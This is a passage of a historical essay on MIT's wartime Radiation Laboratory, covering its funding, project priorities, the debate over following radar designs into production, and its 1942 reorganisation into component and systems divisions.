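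The first tests failed because the beam sometimes picked up the aircraft's reflection in the ground, which made the aircraft appear to be below the runway. Alvarez and Alfred Loomis then designed a system with three radars. One tracked the traffic around the airfield. The other two used a wavelength of three centimetres and thin, fan-shaped beams, one sweeping up and down to measure the aircraft's height and the other side to side to measure its direction. A set tested in England in 1943 worked, and requests for more came from every theatre of the war.

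A manager who judged projects by their first results might have stopped this one in 1941. But Alvarez worked on the redesign with the chairman of the committee that supervised the laboratory, so the project was unusually well protected. A less well-connected member with an equally good idea might not have had a second chance. Members' recollections also focus on the ideas that worked, because proposals that the services rightly rejected made less interesting stories. This makes it hard to know how often the laboratory's foresight was better than the services'.

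Officers became easier to persuade as they spent more time at the laboratory. Both services had permanent liaison offices there, and the Navy's grew to about thirty officers. By early 1945 an average of fifty officers visited every day for meetings, about one for every two dozen of the laboratory's scientists and engineers. DuBridge recalled that at first the officers worried that the physicists were careless about spies, and the physicists were uneasy about military secrecy. The officers stationed at the laboratory soon came to share the staff's enthusiasm. This gave the laboratory allies within the services, but it also meant that the officers who knew its work best were probably not its toughest critics.

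Information also flowed from the armed forces to the laboratory. DuBridge sat on the radar committee of the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the senior British and American commanders. The committee discussed what radar the forces needed and how they should use it. Officers who came to see a new radar set could also explain any problems with the previous one.

The laboratory could build a prototype on its own initiative, but only the Army or Navy could order it in quantity, provide the aircraft or ships to carry it and assign people to operate it. The gun-laying radar, for example, began as a truck-mounted research set that nobody intended as a weapon. The Army's Coast Artillery Board tested it in February 1942 and judged it better than any other radar it had tried for the purpose, and on 2 April the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 of them. The services could also stop a project by declining to order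 the equipment, but by then the laboratory's scientists had already spent time on it.

### Money for quick decisions

DuBridge could start projects quickly because he rarely had to wait for money. New people were arriving every week in early 1941, and the laboratory needed to promise jobs before the government had settled its next budget. MIT agreed to cover the laboratory's costs through mid-1941 if federal money came late. A Rockefeller pledge of up to $500,000, slightly more than the NDRC's initial $455,000, backed MIT's guarantee. The laboratory never needed the pledge, but having it made hiring much less risky.

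After OSRD took over the NDRC in mid-1941, the money came from the president's emergency funds, congressional appropriations, and the Army and Navy. OSRD's contracts reimbursed the full cost of the research, including a share of the university's general expenses, such as running its buildings and offices. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides would have had to agree beforehand on what the laboratory would deliver and at what price, and renegotiate whenever the plan changed. Nobody could have sensibly set those terms in 1940 for a radar that did not exist yet. Reimbursement made it much easier for DuBridge to move people between projects mid-year.

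A contractor that is reimbursed for whatever it spends has little reason to economize. The NDRC could limit total spending, but much of the restraint inside the laboratory must have come from Wheeler Loomis's refusals.

The contract also gave the government ownership of any inventions, rather than a licence to use them. This probably made it easier to share designs between groups and with competing manufacturers, since neither MIT nor the inventor could earn royalties by withholding them. DuBridge called the laboratory a "quasi-governmental agency", which seems fair, since the government funded it and owned its inventions, while scientists on a university's payroll chose most of the projects.

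### From night fighters to submarines

The laboratory took nearly a year to make its largest change of direction before Pearl Harbor, from airborne interception radar, its original top priority, to radar for hunting submarines.

On 27 March 1941, Edwin McMillan's team, with Edward Bowen and other scientists aboard, diverted a test flight to the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, where their radar found surfaced submarines. The result mattered because submarines of the time had to spend many hours on the surface to run their engines and recharge their batteries. Patrol aircraft already had long-wave radar for finding them, but it performed poorly because echoes from the waves hid a submarine until the aircraft was close, and the submarine could detect the radar's transmissions and dive.

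The discovery apparently did little to change the laboratory's priorities for the next three months. Interception still came first, and the United States was not yet at war with Germany.

By then Britain's needs had changed. The Luftwaffe's daylight offensive had failed, and German submarines operating from French ports were sinking merchant ships faster than Allied shipyards could replace them. In July 1941 Denis Robinson arrived from TRE with instructions to turn the laboratory towards anti-submarine radar. DuBridge began to phase out the interception project and raised the priority of radars for finding ships and submarines from the air. That same month, five of the laboratory's members were in England comparing their interception radar with its British equivalent, so the laboratory was still working on the project after its original customers had begun to want something else.

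By the autumn the laboratory had at least five projects for airborne radar against ships and submarines, each for a different type of aircraft. Aircraft differ in how much space and electrical power they can spare, and nobody knew yet which types would be used most against them. There was therefore a reason to pursue separate designs, even though they look like duplication that a firmer authority would have prevented.

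German submarines began attacking ships off the American east coast in early 1942, when the coast had almost no defences. In January and February, Army aircraft without radar flew 8,000 hours and attacked only four submarines. DuBridge made submarine-hunting radar the laboratory's highest priority. In February, about eleven months after the flight to New London, ten Army bombers arrived at Boston's airport, and the laboratory immediately started fitting them with microwave sets.

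This history weakens the claim that the laboratory's scientists were good at foreseeing military needs. They discovered by accident that their radar could detect submarines, and they didn't treat this as urgent until a British visitor pushed them to. But the American services would probably not have moved any faster if they had been in control. The Army, which owned the bombers, sent ten of them to be fitted with microwave radar only after submarines had started sinking ships off the American coast. By then the laboratory had been working on suitable sets for months, without waiting for the Army to want them.

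The shift also shows that the laboratory was run less by committee than its weekly meetings suggest. DuBridge seems to have made the main decisions himself in both July 1941 and early 1942, though he probably discussed them with his colleagues first, as he usually did. It helped that one person had the authority to demote the project that had brought many of them to MIT, because a group of equals might have struggled to do so.

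The interception radar eventually reached the services. Greenstein reports that the laboratory designed and built it in three months, and that mounting it on the Black Widow, an American night fighter, took another year. The first of a small batch of American microwave sets for hunting submarines entered service with the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command in January 1943, aboard a long-range Liberator bomber. Seven more had arrived by June, and a British squadron flew them over the mid-Atlantic.

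## Research only, or follow-through into production

The laboratory's founders expected its work on each radar to end early. Under the original plan, which Baxter quotes from DuBridge's summary report, the laboratory would build a "breadboard" model, a working set with its parts laid out for testing. If the Army or Navy accepted it, a manufacturer would handle everything else up to final use. DuBridge wrote that this proved possible "only in a very few cases." At the end of 1941, after more than a year of work, American forces still had no microwave radar in regular use.

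Until Pearl Harbor, DuBridge half expected the laboratory to close sometime in 1942. After the attack, he sold his house in Rochester and moved to the Boston area. The laboratory would now probably last as long as the war, and its leaders had to decide whether to do only research or stay involved as their radars were manufactured and used in the field.

### The argument after Pearl Harbor

In the week after the attack, DuBridge and several colleagues began to discuss expansion informally, and the group leaders debated it for the next three months. DuBridge counted six jobs that somebody would have to do once a radar had passed its first tests:

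- engineering design, which turns a working model into equipment that a factory can make and a soldier can use
- crash production, or building a few sets by hand while a manufacturer prepared for mass production
- installation in aircraft, in ships and on the ground
- training for the people who would operate and repair the sets
- maintenance in the field
- operational analysis, the study of how well a radar performed in service and how to use it better

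DuBridge estimated that all this would take 3,000 people, six times as many as the laboratory had. If research had stayed the same size, about five of every six people there would have been doing other work. He was therefore considering a different kind of organization as well as a bigger one. His estimate was roughly right. The laboratory had 2,700 employees at the end of 1943 and finished the war with about 30 percent more than he had predicted.

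Some of the companies' representatives on the Microwave Committee opposed further growth, arguing that the laboratory was moving into industry's work and was not properly set up for engineering. This was a fair description of the laboratory in 1941, since most of its scientists had spent their careers building one piece of apparatus at a time for their own use. General Electric and Westinghouse had draughtsmen, toolmakers and production engineers who knew how to design a device so that a thousand copies would all work. To match them, the laboratory would have had to compete for engineers just as the companies were about to start building radars, or take physicists away from research that few others could do.

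Some early handoffs also supported the companies' position. A company with good engineers could evidently do a lot with a prototype and a little advice. In May 1941 the laboratory put an experimental radar on the destroyer *Semmes*. By the end of the summer the Navy had ordered a production version from Raytheon, which became one of the most widely used shipboard radars of the war. When the laboratory lent Bell an interception radar to help it design a production model, only two of the laboratory's engineers went with it. A descendant of Bell's model became the standard American night-fighter radar in 1943.

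Alfred Loomis, the committee's chairman, led the other side. He believed firmly in "follow through", which meant staying with a radar until it worked in the hands of the people who needed it. This was hard to dispute because few people outside the laboratory and a handful of large companies had ever worked with ten-centimetre microwaves, so a manufacturer new to the field would have had nobody to ask when its first sets failed. Time was also short. German submarines were attacking ships off the American coast by January 1942, and a radar that worked on a roof in Cambridge was no use against them until it was in service.

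Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The company representatives worked for firms that would receive the orders, and Loomis had helped to found the laboratory he was defending. Historians know about the dispute largely from Guerlac, the laboratory's own historian, so the industrial members may have had better arguments than the ones that survive.

The committee sided with Loomis and recommended "a severalfold increase" in the number of scientists and engineers on the laboratory's research and development. In March 1942 DuBridge reorganized the laboratory into divisions to absorb them. Some people in the NDRC still thought the laboratory had become too large to run efficiently and wanted to divide it among several universities, but they lost that argument too.

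### Why a copy didn't work like the original

The companies wanted the laboratory to stop at the prototype, but it could not, because copies with the right physical design often performed worse than the original, and production sets needed extensive re-engineering.

This is partly because at microwave wavelengths the shape of the metal is part of the circuit. A ten-centimetre magnetron runs at 3,000 megacycles, and making its cavities 1 percent too large lowers the frequency by about 30 megacycles. A receiver designed for pulses a millionth of a second long accepts a band only a few megacycles wide, so it would miss the echoes until somebody retuned it. The physicist who had built a prototype could do this in a few minutes, but a soldier with a few weeks of training might not even know what was wrong. So a manufacturer had to make the part more precisely or make the set much easier to adjust.

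A drawing of the prototype doesn't show everything that production and use in the field require. Someone building a single set can try several crystal detectors and keep the best one, while a factory has to use nearly all the crystals it buys. Equipment for ships and aircraft must also survive vibration, damp and cold that a prototype on a roof isn't exposed to.

Philco's work on a radar for Navy airships shows how a good manufacturer could deal with these problems. Navy officers met at the laboratory on 17 February 1942 and chose a ten-centimetre set built around a new lightweight pulser, the unit that supplies the transmitter with short bursts of power. Stromberg-Carlson was already making the pulser, and Philco received the contract for the radar. Its engineers set up long assembly lines and developed several hundred instruments to test each set. The finished radar weighed 300 pounds and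 could detect a convoy at 85 sea miles. The laboratory's physicists had never organized production on this scale, so the companies were right to think they were better at it.

Mass production took many months to start, and nobody in the armed forces had the job of supplying new radars in the meantime. The services' research groups considered their work finished once they had demonstrated a device. The agencies that bought equipment objected to anything not yet standardized for mass production. Both had good reasons. A research group that stayed with every device would soon have no time for new ones, and an army with twenty slightly different versions of a radar would need twenty sets of spare parts and manuals.

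Together, though, these policies meant that the services could not get the first ten or fifty sets of a new radar until a factory was ready to make hundreds. Those early sets could be unusually valuable. German submarines, for instance, could not yet detect ten-centimetre waves, so each month of delay left less time to use the new radar before they could.

### The Research Construction Company

The NDRC authorized a model shop for the laboratory in September 1941, three months before Pearl Harbor. The laboratory had already begun to build equipment in small numbers. In February 1941 the Army had asked for fifteen interception radars for early experimental models of a new night fighter, and the British had asked for ten more. The dispute that winter was therefore about how far to expand this work.

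The shop became the Research Construction Company, a subsidiary of Research Corporation, a foundation that held patents on industrial processes. According to Research Corporation's *Research Corp MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012), the shop occupied a 20,000-square-foot building at 230 Albany Street, close to the laboratory. That was about twice the space the laboratory had started in. Vannevar Bush and Karl Compton both sat on the foundation's board, so they again had ties to an organization that received NDRC work. But the company worked on a "no-profit and no-loss" basis, which limited what the foundation could gain.

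A secret memorandum of 29 January 1942 described a modest role for the shop. It would build models of the laboratory's designs, most of which would go to the services for tests, while some would return to the laboratory for further development. A larger factory would then manufacture the useful ones. By the date of the memorandum, though, the shop already had an order for much more than a few models. On 17 December 1941, ten days after Pearl Harbor, the Signal Corps had ordered fifty sets of the SCR-582, a ground radar that watched for ships and low-flying aircraft. (SCR stood for "Set, Complete, Radio".)

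The shop built all fifty radars in 1942. American forces took five ashore in North Africa that November, less than eleven months after the order, and these became the first microwave ground radars used in combat. Two improved versions went to the Panama Canal, where the existing long-wave radars were poor at detecting low-flying aircraft.

Crash orders of this kind soon became the shop's main work. The shop also built seventeen submarine-hunting radars for Liberator bombers and delivered fourteen to the British between August and December 1942. The first aircraft carrying one did not enter service with Coastal Command until January 1943. Building the radars quickly could shorten only part of the delay, because each one still needed an aircraft and a trained crew.

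A hand-built set could also be used until factory-made sets were ready. In March 1943 the laboratory's prototype radar for controlling night fighters from an aircraft carrier went aboard the *Lexington*. General Electric's first production set came off the assembly line in August, so the *Lexington* had the radar at least five months earlier than if the Navy had waited. The prototype saw a lot of service in the Pacific before a production set replaced it.

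Between 1943 and 1945 the crash programme, which the staff called "red ticket", delivered more than $30 million worth of equipment to the Army and Navy, or about 22 percent of all the money allocated to NDRC Division 14, the former Microwave Committee. Baxter gives $25 million for the equipment that the laboratory and the Research Construction Company supplied directly, and Research Corporation puts the construction company's output at $12 million in parts and apparatus. The totals probably differ in what they include, such as components bought from other firms. Even the highest is about 2 percent of the $1.5 billion worth of equipment that industry built to the laboratory's designs.

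### From a rooftop to the guns at Anzio

The laboratory handed off its gun-laying radar, the SCR-584, in a more conventional way. A manufacturer engineered the production model, and factories built it in large numbers. The radar took nearly three years to get from its first successful test to combat.

British and Canadian teams planned to add microwaves to the existing kind of gun-laying radar, in which operators kept the antenna pointed at the target by hand. Louis Ridenour's group at the laboratory, which included Ivan Getting and Lee Davenport, wanted the radar to follow the target automatically. They used conical scanning, a method Alfred Loomis had suggested. The radar's beam points slightly to one side of the antenna's axis and spins rapidly around it, tracing a cone. If the target is on the axis, its echo stays constant. If the target is to the left, the echo gets stronger each time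 the beam swings left and weaker each time it swings right. The radar uses the timing of these changes to work out which way the antenna is off, and motors turn the antenna until the echo is steady.

The group mounted the antenna on a motor-driven gun turret that General Electric had developed for a bomber, with a camera in place of the guns. Few aircraft flew over Boston, so David Griggs, a geologist from Harvard, flew his own light plane around Cambridge as a target while Davenport sat in the back seat and reported by radio. On 31 May 1941 the radar followed the plane automatically, the first time any radar had done so.

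DuBridge approved the purchase of a truck the next month, and Getting's team began fitting the system into it in an old hangar. By September they had mounted a 48-inch dish on the turret. The truck went to Fort Hancock in New Jersey for its first trials in late November, but the attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted them. In February 1942 it moved to Fort Monroe in Virginia, where the Army's Coast Artillery Board put it through more than sixty tracking runs. The system's probable error was less than 0.06 degrees in angle and about twenty yards in distance. A 48-inch dish produces a beam nearly 5 degrees wide at ten centimetres, so conical scanning had reduced the angular error to about one-eightieth of the beam's width.

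The radar's measurements alone weren't enough to hit an aeroplane, which moves a long way while a shell is in the air. Bell Laboratories had designed an electronic computer that used those measurements to predict where the target would be when the shell arrived. In firing tests, guns directed by the radar and computer shot down towed targets with as few as eight rounds. The Army saw a complete demonstration on 1 April, and the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 sets the next day. Bell's engineers contributed about as much to this result as the Radiation Laboratory's physicists did, which is another reason to take the companies' confidence in their own engineering seriously.

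General Electric engineered the production model and built it with Westinghouse. FortWiki's *SCR 584* lists Chrysler as a third builder. The first operational set was ready in May 1943, thirteen months after the order, but bureaucratic problems then delayed deliveries to troops at the front. A Signal Corps laboratory's secret progress report for August 1943, reproduced in InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584*, records that the Army also revised some of its requirements, approving the changes in late December 1942, almost nine months after placing its order. The report also records that the Chief Signal Officer ordered the radar repackaged, probably to make it easier to move, since a later version weighed 12,000 pounds instead of 20,000.

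The SCR-584 was first used in combat in February 1944 at Anzio, Italy, where German aircraft were attacking an Allied beachhead, about 32 months after the rooftop test and 22 months after the order. The Army had at least one working production set for the last nine of those months, so a faster laboratory or factory could not have removed the whole delay. Manufacturers eventually built nearly 1,700 sets.

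### Five hand-built sets and an order for a hundred

With the Microwave Early Warning radar, the laboratory did not wait for the factory. Luis Alvarez thought of the radar in the months after Pearl Harbor, when a Japanese air attack on the West Coast seemed possible. He wanted a set with the range of the long-wave radars that could also distinguish aircraft flying close together and detect those flying low.

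The design called for a million watts of power, nearly seventy times the roughly 15 kilowatts that the British magnetron had produced in tests at Bell Laboratories in 1940. By the fourth-power rule, that increase would not quite triple the range. Much of the radar's improvement therefore came from its antenna, which was 25 feet wide and produced a beam only 0.8 degrees across. The waves came from a row of 106 small radiators in front of a long curved reflector.

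Early versions of this antenna had a serious fault. Their radiators were too far apart, so the waves reinforced one another in other directions as well as straight ahead, creating false beams. Aircraft several degrees to one side of the main beam showed up on the screen as though they were in the middle of it. In May 1942 Alvarez halved the spacing by adding a second set of radiators between the existing ones. The new radiators were half a cycle out of step with their neighbours, so he reversed every other radiator in the row to bring them back into step, and the false beams largely disappeared. A manufacturer that had copied the antenna exactly in April would have reproduced the fault.

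In the summer of 1943 General Electric received an order for 100 radar sets but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. Each set weighed 66 tonnes and took eight trucks to move. The laboratory agreed to build five by hand. The first reached Start Point, on the coast of Devon, in January 1944, and it helped control Allied fighters on D-Day that June. The hand-built sets were the only ones available for operations during the war.

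| | SCR-584 | Microwave Early Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | First automatic tracking, 31 May 1941 | Alvarez's idea, early 1942 |
| Production order | 1,256 sets, 2 April 1942 | 100 sets, summer 1943 |
| First factory-built set | May 1943 | Not expected before early 1945 |
| First use overseas | February 1944, factory-built | January 1944, hand-built |
| Supply | Nearly 1,700 factory-built | Five hand-built for wartime use |

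The Radiation Laboratory built the Microwave Early Warning radar by hand and had it in service about a year before General Electric could have delivered one. D-Day fell within that year. This is the clearest case for Loomis's policy, because if the lab had waited for General Electric, as originally planned, the radar would have arrived too late for most of the war in Europe.

The same approach would have done much less for the gun-laying radar, the SCR-584. One early-warning set could watch for aircraft within 200 miles, an area of about 125,000 square miles, so a few sets made a difference to a whole campaign. An SCR-584 could track a target automatically only within about 18 miles, and each one directed one battery of four guns. The Army's first order would have equipped about 5,000 guns, and no model shop could have built that many sets. Crash production made sense for a radar that was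 useful in small numbers, or for the first few copies of one that the services would later need in the thousands.

### Teaching the manufacturers

The laboratory eventually dealt with more than a hundred industrial contractors, or hundreds of firms counting subcontractors and suppliers. Many knew nothing about microwaves. A maker of automobile locks became the armed forces' source of parts for waveguides, the hollow pipes that carry microwaves around a radar. The company could already machine small metal parts accurately, but it had to learn which dimensions affected the waves. An automobile manufacturer built precision antenna mounts.

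These companies often needed the laboratory's help to work out how to produce a part before the services could order it. At first the laboratory mostly sent its own people to the factories, where they could see the machines, meet the workers and find out why a set had failed its tests. But a physicist who spent months at a factory could not do research then, and could help only one company.

In January 1943 Philco started sending its engineers and production staff to Cambridge instead, and other manufacturers increasingly did the same. The visitors learned the techniques at the laboratory and worked on the prototype alongside its designers. This probably used the physicists' time better, because they could teach people from several companies without leaving their own work. While the design was still easy to change, the production engineers could also object to parts that would be hard to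 manufacture. Under the breadboard plan, they would have seen the radar only after the laboratory had finished with it.

The visits also reduced the conflict that the industrial members had complained about, since the companies' engineers now helped with the laboratory's designs. By June 1943 the Army and Navy had received nearly 6,000 radars of the laboratory's design and had 22,000 more on order. Production of all types had passed 2,000 a month. DuBridge later credited the country's radar industry to the combined effort of his own laboratory and British, Army, Navy and industrial ones.

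### What follow-through cost, and who was right

The scientists' time spent on follow-through is harder to measure than the money. During 1942 the number of radar systems under development rose from twenty to nearly fifty, while the number of employees rose from 450 to 1,700, so the number of people per system rose from about 22 to about 34. Some of the additional people were building up fundamental research, but the figures are consistent with each radar now needing more work after the physicists had got it going.

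More staff moved towards this work in 1943, a year DuBridge described as mainly one of engineering and production. The laboratory gained about a thousand employees that year, but Baxter thought the change in the kind of work mattered far more than the increase in numbers. OSRD paid for some basic research elsewhere. It had funded a microwave laboratory under Isidor Rabi at Columbia in 1942, and about twenty smaller contracts went to other institutions, mostly for microwave theory and basic electronics. The Radiation Laboratory assigned a staff member to keep in touch with each of these smaller contractors, so research moved out of the laboratory still took up some of its scientists' time.

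Project Cadillac, which put a radar in an aircraft so that a fleet could see over the horizon, is the best-documented example of the staff time and money that follow-through into production could take. The Navy formally asked for the system in February 1944 and received the first production unit thirteen months later. In the summer of 1945 the project took up about 20 percent of the technical staff's time, and its outside purchases came to 12 percent of everything the laboratory spent in five years. The system arrived too late to affect the outcome of the war. Physicists working only on research could not have delivered it, but they would have been free to work on something else.

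Follow-through did not always take many people, though. The group that developed the Loran navigation system had only 73. Its engineers supervised the installation of stations in Nova Scotia, Newfoundland, Labrador and Greenland in the autumn and winter of 1942, and by July 1943 the laboratory had handed the network over to the American Coast Guard and the Canadian Navy. By the end of the war the system had 70 stations and 75,000 receivers. The laboratory did not need to grow with the number of users, because other organizations ran the system once it worked.

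The laboratory also kept up its research in the first year after it took on engineering, which weakens the industrial members' objection to expansion. In 1942, while its ten-centimetre radars were only just going into production, it finished developing three-centimetre radar, which gave a much sharper picture and later made the H2X bombing radar possible. Baxter considered the three-centimetre work the laboratory's greatest achievement of the year.

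Loomis was right that the laboratory had to stay with its radars into production. The breadboard plan rarely worked, the services would not order small numbers of unfinished equipment, and the early-warning radar would have arrived about a year later without hand-built sets. Loomis's own official report estimated that each dollar spent on Division 14's research and development produced more than ten dollars' worth of military equipment. That figure reflects how much radar the services bought, so we can't tell from it how much they would have bought if the companies had taken over sooner.

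The industrial members were right that manufacturing belonged to industry, and it stayed there. They were also right that the laboratory was not set up for engineering in 1941, but the solution turned out to be hiring engineers rather than stopping at research. Experienced companies such as Bell and Raytheon might have managed with a prototype and a few advisers, but the lock maker could not have, and there were too few experienced companies to build all the radar the services wanted.

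## Grouping people by component or by application

While the laboratory's leaders argued about production in early 1942, they also had to decide how to group the thousands of people they expected to hire. They could group people by the part of a radar they made, so that everyone who designed receivers worked together, or by what the finished radar was for, so that someone designing a receiver for an aircraft radar worked with the people designing the rest of that radar.

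### Eight sections for one radar

The laboratory began by grouping people by component. At their first group meeting, in November 1940, its members set up seven sections for the components and the theory behind them:

- pulse modulators, or pulsers
- transmitter tubes, mainly the magnetron
- antennas
- receivers
- cathode-ray tubes, which display the echoes
- klystrons, which the receiver needs to process an echo
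- theory

An eighth section put the parts together into a working radar.

Members chose their own sections. Rabi recalled that they "chose up just like a baseball team." This was reasonable because hardly any of them had worked with microwaves, so a manager would have had little basis for assigning them. The sections were also small enough that anyone who had picked the wrong one could easily move. About fifteen physicists attended the meeting, or two per section, and in mid-December there were still only about four per section.

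This arrangement suited the laboratory's first winter. The laboratory was concentrating on one radar, the interception set, so the eighth section had only one set to assemble. DuBridge wrote in Henney's volume that parts for microwave radar did not exist in 1940. Most of the hard problems were therefore inside the components, as with Lawson's switch.

### Too many projects for the old sections

By the start of 1942 the laboratory was developing twenty radar systems, and each needed something from nearly every component section. With seven sections, three projects meant 21 working relationships to maintain, twenty projects meant 140, and the nearly fifty systems of late 1942 would have meant about 350. The laboratory also occupied five separate sites by then, so a receiver designer could no longer find out what every project needed by walking down the corridor.

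No one person led all the projects with similar uses. For example, at least five radars for hunting ships and submarines each went into a different type of aircraft, and their designers presumably competed for the same receiver specialists. The Steering Committee could rank the projects, but it met once a week and could hardly settle every request for a part.

Follow-through made the problem worse, because someone who installs a radar in a bomber or trains its crew has to understand the whole set, and an antenna specialist usually doesn't. To take on these jobs, the laboratory needed bigger systems groups with stronger leadership.

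Several plans for reorganizing the laboratory circulated in the three months after Pearl Harbor. The main disagreement was between Edward Bowen, the British liaison officer, and the people who worked on components.

### Bowen's plan for three independent units

Bowen wanted to split the laboratory into three independent units, for radar on the ground, on ships and in aircraft. In this "vertical" structure, each unit would make its own components and handle its radars through to the finished set. He based the plan on experience at TRE, the British laboratory he had come from.

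Aircraft, ship and ground radar face different limits. An aircraft can spare little weight or electrical power, and its radar has to work in thin, cold air. A ship has more room and power, but it rolls and the air is salty. A ground set may have to travel on a truck. A receiver group serving all three might settle on a compromise that suits none of them very well, while a group that works only on aircraft can learn what aircraft need.

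Bowen's plan would also have made clear who was responsible for a late or faulty radar. The head of the airborne unit could have moved people from antennas to receivers without asking anyone else. In a laboratory organized by component, that person would have had to wait for the receiver group to finish its work for the Navy's ships.

Bowen's plan would also have made the laboratory easier to run. DuBridge expected it to reach 3,000 people, and the plan would have divided them into three units of about 1,000. Some people in the NDRC wanted to split the laboratory among several universities, and the plan would have brought some of the benefit of doing so while keeping everyone in Cambridge.

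The plan's most obvious drawback was that it might have required too many specialists. If each of the three units had needed its own version of the original seven sections, the laboratory would have had to staff 21 sections instead of seven, when very few Americans understood microwave receivers. Each unit might also have solved the same problem separately, and the services would have had to stock three sets of spare parts.

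It would also have only moved the original problem. The airborne unit alone would have had at least five radars for hunting ships and submarines, as well as sets for interception and later for bombing. The people working on them would soon have wanted to share a receiver group, and the unit's head would again have had to choose between grouping people by component and by application.

### The component researchers' plan

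The component researchers wanted a "horizontal" structure, in which they would stay together and serve every project. They did not want to lose the practical feedback from the people using their components, which they argued motivated their best work.

A receiver group that serves aircraft, ships and ground stations sees its designs fail in more ways than a group that serves only one of them. If crystals burn out in both a bomber and a destroyer, the cause is probably the crystal or the switch that protects it. A group that saw only the bomber might blame the aircraft's power supply. Improvements also spread faster from a shared group. After the trials in England showed in 1941 that the laboratory had been wrong to give up crystals, one receiver group could correct the mistake for every project, whereas under Bowen's plan three groups would have had to do so separately.

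Component researchers could also work on things that no project had asked for. The magnetron group began developing a three-centimetre magnetron soon after the first ten-centimetre ones arrived from Bell Laboratories. According to DuBridge's account in Henney's volume, the group had one running by the spring of 1941, with help from Raytheon's model shop. Nobody had yet finished a ten-centimetre radar for the services, so the head of an airborne unit would have had good reason to put those people on the interception set instead. The three-centimetre magnetron later went into radars for bombing through cloud and for landing aircraft in fog, which would have belonged to different units in Bowen's plan.

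Work on one version of a component often helped with another. For example, other engineers at the laboratory started from Lawson's switch for ten-centimetre radar when they designed one for three centimetres.

DuBridge came to agree with much of this. He wrote that separating work on components from work on complete sets let people concentrate on the components and made possible "a degree of standardization", which he considered essential for economical production. But he thought there could be too much contact with users. He wrote that protecting long-range research from the pressure to finish equipment was always a struggle. Rabi's laboratory at Columbia, which played a leading part in the work on wavelengths of about one centimetre, was deliberately isolated from that pressure.

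The one-centimetre work doesn't clearly show that isolation was better. It solved most of its very difficult technical problems, but the equipment was only entering production when the war ended. Closer contact with people who had to use radar in damp air might have revealed sooner that water vapour absorbs one-centimetre waves, though the physicists at MIT had missed this too.

The horizontal plan also had a serious weakness, because each group could do good work on its part while nobody made sure that the whole radar was light enough, finished on time and simple enough for its crew to use. The original eighth section had done that job for one radar but could not do it for fifty.

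### The compromise of March 1942

DuBridge combined the two plans. He gathered the component groups into divisions of their own, as their members wanted. He also put the systems groups that worked on related applications under a single head, which gave Bowen part of what he had asked for. But the systems divisions did not get their own component groups and had to rely on the component divisions, which served the whole laboratory.

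The two largest divisions both worked on components, so the compromise favored the component researchers in numbers. The systems divisions had to follow developments in both the war and the components, and then design the best radar they could for each use.

The laboratory had ten divisions at first and later twelve. DuBridge expected 3,000 people, so ten divisions would have averaged 300 each, close to the size of the entire laboratory in the autumn of 1941. The table shows the main divisions and omits most of the administration.

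| Division | Work | Heads and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Microwave physics and new techniques | Isidor Rabi |
| Transmitter components | Magnetrons, pulsers and related parts | One of the two largest divisions |
| 6, receiver components | Receivers and related parts | Robert Bacher until mid-1943 |
| 7, special systems | Projects outside the other systems divisions | Luis Alvarez; became the beacons division under Louis Turner |
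| 8, ground and ship systems | Radar for bases, armies and fleets | Kenneth Bainbridge, who left for Los Alamos |
| Airborne systems | Radar for aircraft | Milton White was a later head |
| Systems engineering and production | Preparing sets for manufacture | Lauriston Marshall; became the ground and ships division |
| Fire control | Radar for aiming guns | Ivan Getting was a later head |
| 11, navigation | Loran | Added after March 1942 |
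| 12, field operations | Work with radar in use, including the British Branch | Added after March 1942 |

DuBridge and the Steering Committee built the divisions around the strongest scientists available, instead of designing a complete structure and then finding people to run it. Few physicists in 1942 had led more than a couple of dozen people, and a poor head could harm a division of 300 more than an awkward boundary with another division would. The laboratory's scientists would probably also have resisted a head they didn't respect.

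The disadvantage of defining a group around one person is that its boundaries can stop making sense when that person leaves. "Special systems", for instance, makes more sense as a place for Alvarez, since it doesn't describe a part or a use of radar. His ideas included the early-warning radar and the system for landing aircraft in fog.

### How a request for a receiver travelled

Suppose the Navy wanted a ten-centimetre radar for a new patrol aircraft in the summer of 1942. The Steering Committee would decide how urgent it was, and a systems group in the airborne division would work out what the set had to do. Perhaps the crew needed to distinguish two vessels 50 yards apart. A pulse lasting a millionth of a second is too long for that, because its echoes from objects less than about 160 yards apart overlap. So the group would want pulses about a quarter as long, which can separate objects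 40 yards apart.

The group would take this request to Division 6, the receiver division. A ten-centimetre echo arrives at about 3,000 megacycles, too high for ordinary amplifiers of the time. A crystal in the receiver mixes the echo with a steady signal from a small klystron at, say, 3,030 megacycles. This produces a signal at the difference, 30 megacycles, which ordinary tubes can amplify.

The amplifier must pass a band of frequencies whose width is roughly one divided by the length of the pulse, or about 1 megacycle for a pulse of a millionth of a second and 4 megacycles for one a quarter as long. But a band four times as wide lets in four times as much noise, so the echo must be four times stronger to stand out. If the transmitter's power stays the same, the fourth-power rule means that the radar's range drops by about 30 percent.

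The receiver group would therefore have to ask the systems group whether the crew cared more about separating vessels or about finding them from farther away. The systems group might not have realized there was a choice to make. The two groups might agree on two pulse lengths, a long one for searching and a short one for a closer look, but then they would also need the transmitter division to change the pulser. Or the receiver group might already have a suitable amplifier that it had designed for a ship, which would save everyone several months.

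If the receiver group was too busy, the systems group could not order it to put the patrol aircraft first. The two division heads could try to agree, and if they failed, they could take the matter to the Steering Committee, where both sat. This took longer than an order from the head of one of Bowen's units would have, but the committee could compare the patrol aircraft with everything else waiting for a receiver, including work for ships and guns.

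When the finished set performed badly, each group had an incentive to blame another group's part. The Experimental Systems Group, which Lawson had organized in the autumn of 1941, gave the laboratory a good way to settle these arguments. It kept carefully calibrated radars as a standard for comparison and helped the other groups test their components. If a suspect receiver worked well in one of these radars, the fault was probably elsewhere. Lawson had seen how useful such comparisons were during the trials in England in July 1941.

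### Friction and mutual education

Guerlac reported friction between the component and systems groups, which had different temperaments and priorities. Some of the friction came from the work itself. A component researcher who expected to double a crystal's sensitivity in another month would want to keep working on it, while a systems group with an aircraft waiting at the airport would want to use the crystal it had already tested.

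Guerlac nevertheless thought that the groups' dependence on each other was "an invaluable source of stimulation and mutual education." This seems plausible, because in the receiver example each side has to learn something about the other's work before either can make a good decision. Under Bowen's plan, the two sides would also have talked, but a unit head could have ended an argument before anyone learned much from it.

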